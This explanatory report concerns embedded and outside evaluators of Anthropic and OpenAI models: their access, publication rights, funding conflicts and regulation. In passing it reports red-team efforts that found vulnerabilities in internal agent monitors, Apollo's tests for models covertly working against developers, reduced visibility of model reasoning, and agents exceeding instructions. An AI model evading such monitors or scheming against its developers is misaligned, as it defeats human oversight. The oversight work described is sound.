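METR, the nonprofit research group that later investigated the Hugging Face attack, tested early versions of GPT-4 and Claude, but wrote in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that this work should not be called an audit. METR did all of it under a confidentiality agreement, had no right or duty to tell outsiders what it found, and lacked the access it needed for a proper evaluation. Nobody formally expected the results to affect a release.

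Outside testing has grown since then. OpenAI had outside groups test whether GPT-5 could, among other things, work alone for long periods, deceive people, plan laboratory work or attack computer networks. Such groups use their own methods, which helps when the developer's methods are faulty. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, distinguishes this kind of testing from confirmatory assessment, in which an outsider examines how the developer ran its own tests and whether the results support the developer's conclusions. A confirmatory assessor could have spotted the mistake with the password filter directly, but only if the company had shown the assessor how its engineers built the filter.

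Embedded evaluation is meant to give outside evaluators an insider's knowledge. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged it on 12 September 2026, in an essay arguing that AI companies should improve their models more slowly. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, with "employee-like access". Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, welcomed the idea but warned against letting a few organisations control the oversight, according to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*.

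Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision. A large bank knows more about its own risks than any outsider does, so regulators station examiners inside it. Anthropic admits the comparison is imperfect, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. The biggest difference is probably that a bank examiner works for a regulator with legal powers, while an AI company chooses its evaluators and negotiates their terms.

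### Anthropic's terms

Anthropic's first partner for embedded evaluation was the consulting company Accenture, whose specialist AI business, Faculty, leads the work. The work includes red-teaming, testing safeguards and assessing whether the models behave as intended. Anthropic said embedded evaluators would have access "comparable to an employee's", according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture "embedded evaluator" partnership*. They would observe models during training, follow release decisions and check whether the company was keeping its safety commitments. When it announced the deal on 18 September, Anthropic had not settled what evaluators could see or how they would report.

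A month later, Anthropic gave six METR employees company computers, office space and roughly the same internal tools as its own risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic staff may talk to them as they would to a colleague who works on alignment. The METR employees cannot access customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models.

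METR can publish its views on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic can't veto them. Anthropic can require METR to remove information that falls into narrow categories agreed beforehand. METR can then say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed (Infobae, *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado*, 2026).

Barring outside evaluators from details of a model's architecture may matter more than it seems. A new technique in Astra's design reportedly left less of the model's thinking visible. An evaluator who can't study the design may notice that the model's written reasoning has become less informative but not know why. Anthropic fears leaks because evaluators may also work for its rivals. Clubic reports that Anthropic generally tries to share architectural details after an internal check when the stakes are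 high enough, but Anthropic's own staff would judge whether they were.

Anthropic has three tiers of access, and METR is so far the only evaluator in the highest. Evaluators in the middle tier can also publish without Anthropic's approval, but they see less. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in the lowest tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report and needs the company's approval to publish. Reuters reported in October that Anthropic's partnerships other than METR's were at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights. That presumably includes Accenture's, despite the announcement in September.

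### OpenAI's terms

OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Depending on the assessment, these "embedded assessors" can use model checkpoints (versions of a model saved during training), source code, training data and monitoring systems. Each group has a narrower task than METR has at Anthropic. The AI blogger Zvi collected the terms from the announcements.

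A team of six from Apollo will spend four months examining whether a model could secretly work against its developers. It will test four claims: that training did not reward such behaviour, that demanding tests do not bring it out, that models have not tried it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo will publish two reports, which will include the questions it could not assess.

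METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors missed. METR sets its own priorities within that run. METR and OpenAI have provisionally agreed on a second assessment, which would cover the monitoring system. Transluce has six weeks to judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire studies what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, although it will publish some findings.

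| Evaluator | Main task | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accenture's Faculty, at Anthropic | Red-teaming, safeguards, alignment | Promised as comparable to an employee's; more limited at first | Anthropic reserves approval for new evaluators |
| METR, at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | Close to that of internal risk assessors; staff can talk freely | No veto; narrow redactions |
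| SecureBio, at Anthropic | One chapter of a risk report | Narrow | Needs approval |
| Apollo, at OpenAI | Covert misbehaviour; four months | Selected models, training data and approved staff | Two reports, with redactions |
| METR, at OpenAI | One large training run | Checkpoints, training records and monitoring records | OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| Transluce, at OpenAI | Quality of alignment tests; six weeks | Selected models, tests and researchers | Nothing on models used only internally |
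| Goodfire, at OpenAI | Inner workings of models during training | Model internals | Some findings |

Critics objected more to the gap between these terms and Altman's promise than to the choice of assessors. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. If an employee who is not on Apollo's approved list contacts the team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which an engineer with a complaint about her manager is unlikely to want.

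The policy advocate Nathan Calvin called METR's task "extremely narrow", and OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the task was less expansive than METR had proposed. Tomek Korbak, one of the three safety researchers OpenAI had dismissed, wrote that the company had hired assessors "to do a specific job" instead of giving them the access Altman had promised. Another of the three, Mikita Balesni, says that in his last week at OpenAI he saw outside auditors negotiating over small improvements in access, and asked colleagues why this was necessary when Altman had already promised access.

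OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said assessors would get deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models. Both descriptions can be accurate. Access to an unreleased checkpoint is valuable and may be more useful than access to the company's messages for studying one training run. But an assessor would not learn from the training records that a manager had pressured a reviewer.

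Calvin thinks the projects are a reasonable first step. Zvi agrees, but points out that none of the four checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, which he regards as the main reason to embed anyone. None would have been designed to find the 260 engineers who used the fictional coding assistant without the reviewers' permission.

### Who controls the published report?

Anthropic's Dario Amodei said in September that evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later. But as late as 5 October both companies were privately seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two unnamed people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews, a fight over what gets made public*. One of them said Anthropic's position in some of the talks had changed by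 8 October.

Anthropic said this was not an accurate account of all its discussions, and that evaluators it had previously worked with controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications. It confirmed it reserved the right to approve reports by new firms while those firms learned how its models worked. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve the full text of reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

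The companies worry that an evaluator might leak secrets to a competitor. Their concern is reasonable because evaluators can be attacked too. METR disclosed in its *Updates* in August that attackers had stolen a key to its account for using public models and later probed its systems for weaknesses. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive.

According to Reuters, the measures under discussion included having a company employee observe the embedded team at work and barring evaluators from working at two AI companies at once. An observer would make it harder for staff to speak frankly, and METR had asked for private interviews. The second restriction would take away one of evaluators' few natural advantages over internal reviewers, the ability to compare companies. Anthropic's agreement with METR guards against leaks differently. The six METR people inside Anthropic work separately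 from the rest of METR, so even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects don't have access to what the six see.

Under its agreement with OpenAI, Apollo can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions. OpenAI can't demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable.

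How much a reader could learn from a refusal depends on how often the company refuses harmless requests. Suppose that one request in ten concerns a serious failure, and that the company always refuses those. If it also refuses 30% of harmless requests, to protect trade secrets or out of a lawyer's caution, then a refusal raises the chance of a serious failure from 10% to only 27%:

0.10 / (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.30) = 0.27

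If a company refuses only 5% of harmless requests, the chance rises to 69%. A company with little to hide therefore has a reason to confirm as much as it can, and Apollo could help readers by publishing the number of requests as well as the number of refusals. The rule also usefully stops an assessor from publishing office gossip as fact. It is weakest where the only evidence is a conversation, such as a manager telling an engineer to leave a warning out of a report.

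### Who pays the evaluators?

On the day Anthropic announced the Accenture deal, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published an open letter on what would make embedded evaluators "meaningfully independent". More than 200 had signed by October. The letter's minimum conditions for an evaluating organisation, as quoted by AFP, are that AI companies do not own or govern it, that they do no other significant business with it, and that no payment or reward depends on what it finds. The signatories also want evaluators to have broad access, control of their findings and protection from retaliation.

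Accenture does not appear to meet the second condition. In December 2025, Anthropic and Accenture announced a joint business group built around Claude and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use it (Anthropic, 2025). Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out the conflict with the letter. A damning report from Faculty could make it harder for Accenture's consultants to sell Claude to clients.

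Anthropic also pays Accenture for the evaluation, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in the effort over five years. Anthropic says the work is urgent and no settled system for funding it exists. It thinks the money should eventually come from governments or a shared pool. That is a fair answer on payment, but it doesn't address the joint business, which would continue even if a government paid for every evaluation. Clubic reports that Anthropic's own criteria call for evaluators with no stake in the company and no financial dependence on it. Accenture, though, is large enough to afford losing one client, and it plans to evaluate other developers.

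Goodfire's position is also ambiguous. OpenAI reportedly considered buying it for more than $5 billion, and Zvi writes that Goodfire declined because it thought it could do more good on its own. That suggests some independence, but Zvi thinks the project looks a lot like contract work because OpenAI's researchers are the main audience for its findings. The project may well make OpenAI's models safer, but that is a different service from telling the public whether they are safe.

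METR comes closest to the letter's conditions on money. According to METR's *Featured Research*, it accepts no payment for its risk assessments, although AI companies give it access to models and free use of them. Critics including David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, have questioned its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR answers that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. This addresses the most obvious conflict but doesn't fully address the one Sacks raised, because it doesn't cover money from investors in AI companies or friendships.

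METR also has personal ties to OpenAI's overseers. It began as a project of Paul Christiano's Alignment Research Center, and Christiano now sits on OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. Such connections are hard to avoid in a field with so few specialists, and they don't show that METR favours anyone, but they are a reason to publish enough evidence for people without such ties to check the conclusions.

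METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, compared with contributions of $13.6 million in all of 2024, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). With that much money from donors, it can survive without any AI company's business, but it can't do its work without the companies' permission. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

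OpenAI did not pay METR when it and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, wrote their report on the Hugging Face attack. The two groups changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, and said that nothing else important to their conclusions was removed. But they also admitted, with unusual honesty, that some of their drafting and redaction decisions were influenced by a worry about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents. An evaluator who depends on a developer for the next invitation has much the same problem as an employee whose bonus depends on her manager's goodwill.

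### What small outside teams have found

The Hugging Face investigation also shows how much outside evaluators depend on access. METR and Redwood planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They noticed gaps in the data and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit. If they had kept to the original plan, they would have written their report from the incomplete set. They praised the access that OpenAI eventually gave them.

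Outsiders have found weaknesses that internal staff had missed. In March 2026 METR published the results of a three-week test in which one of its staff tried to get past some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor AI agents inside the company, and found several new vulnerabilities. One person each from METR and Redwood then spent three weeks testing OpenAI's monitoring system and also found new vulnerabilities. These projects suited outsiders because a fresh attacker doesn't share the assumptions of the people who built the defences, and a successful attack is hard to dispute. Judging whether a model is safe enough to release involves more interpretation, so an outsider's conclusion will be easier to dispute.

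METR has also examined companies' own risk judgements. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR read a draft of Anthropic's internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions, and five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version of its February risk report. METR tries to mark where its conclusions rest on evidence the public can't see, so readers know which ones they still have to take on trust.

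Outside reviews of risk reports tend to come late. METR published its reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report on 20 October and 5 November. With about 110 days between major releases, a review that takes two or three months arrives when the next model is nearly ready. It can make the company more careful about its next report, but it can't change the release the report was meant to justify. METR also tests some models before release, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, which gives it an earlier chance to object but less time to study the company behind the model.

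METR's *Frontier Risk Report* (2026) assessed the dangers of AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally between mid-February and mid-March. All four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw chains of thought. METR stated that, except where the report noted otherwise, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. An internal reviewer at one of these companies could not have compared all four, because the other three would not have given her access.

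Team size is the most obvious limit on all this work. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He thinks a team that small will spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents, and that its findings will cover only what it had time to examine.

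A small team can still find common problems if it chooses what to read. Suppose six evaluators examine a random sample of 100 agent sessions. If agents exceed their instructions in 3% of sessions, the chance that the sample contains no such session is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%. If the rate is 0.1%, that chance rises to about 90%. So six people might be able to show that a company's agents often misbehave, but they couldn't rule out rare failures, one of which could be catastrophic. The calculation also assumes that the evaluators draw the sample. If the company supplies the 100 sessions, the evaluators learn very little about the others, which is why the missing transcripts at OpenAI mattered.

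### Standards, the White House accord and new laws

The four AI Assurance Levels would help readers tell a brief test from a serious audit. They range from AAL-1, a time-limited audit of particular systems, to AAL-4, continuous verification designed to work even if someone is trying to deceive the auditor. Transluce's six weeks at OpenAI would be near the bottom. METR's continuing presence at Anthropic is closer to the top in some respects, but it relies largely on the company's records being genuine, and nobody has suggested that METR can yet detect a determined attempt to fool it.

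Auditors could also review whether a company has complied with its own safety policy. Compliance is often easier to judge than risk. An auditor can establish whether a model went into internal use before the required tests were finished without knowing the probability of a cyberattack. But a company can pass a compliance review by promising very little, and phrases such as "may be reviewed" give an auditor nothing definite to check. The review would be most useful alongside a separate judgement of whether the policy is strong enough.

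The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and leading AI executives signed in late September, includes independent evaluation among its four safety measures. The one-page accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding". Reuters notes that it does not specify how the reviews should work. According to ITPro, OpenAI cites the accord as a reason for its new assessments. Because the accord let the companies define evaluators' access, OpenAI may well have kept the promise it made at the White House while falling short of Altman's earlier one.

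Some legislators want governments to license the evaluators. Fathom, a policy nonprofit, has proposed "independent verification organisations", which governments would license to test whether AI companies meet safety criteria. Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, included the idea in the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill they introduced in July. In September, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed one bill that establishes a framework for these organisations and another that creates a state registry of AI auditors. Anthropic and OpenAI supported the Californian bills.

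Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, argues that without government oversight evaluators would depend on AI companies for revenue and might "start rubber-stamping stuff". Licensing may not prevent this. Gujarat's pollution auditors had to be certified, but their reports became much more accurate only after factories stopped choosing and paying them. A state that licensed evaluators but let each AI company choose its own would probably get lenient ones. It could instead assign evaluators, or pay them from a common fund financed by fees from every developer, which is close to what Anthropic says it wants in the long run.

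As CNBC describes them, the Californian laws set up a system for recognising auditors but don't require an auditor's approval before a release. The terms that Anthropic and OpenAI have announced cover what evaluators can see and publish, but don't give them a veto either. An embedded evaluator who thinks a model is too dangerous can tell the company and then, within the limits on redaction, the public. However, Transluce can't tell the public about concerns with a model that OpenAI uses only internally.

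An outside finding could still stop a release if it reached someone with the power to halt it. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has that power but few if any staff of its own, so it would benefit greatly from reading the assessors' unredacted findings before deciding whether to halt a release. Anthropic's directors could likewise ask for METR's opinion before a launch. OpenAI and Transluce intend to begin a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027. Transluce would then see how test results affect release decisions, which may make it clearer whether executives pay attention to such findings.
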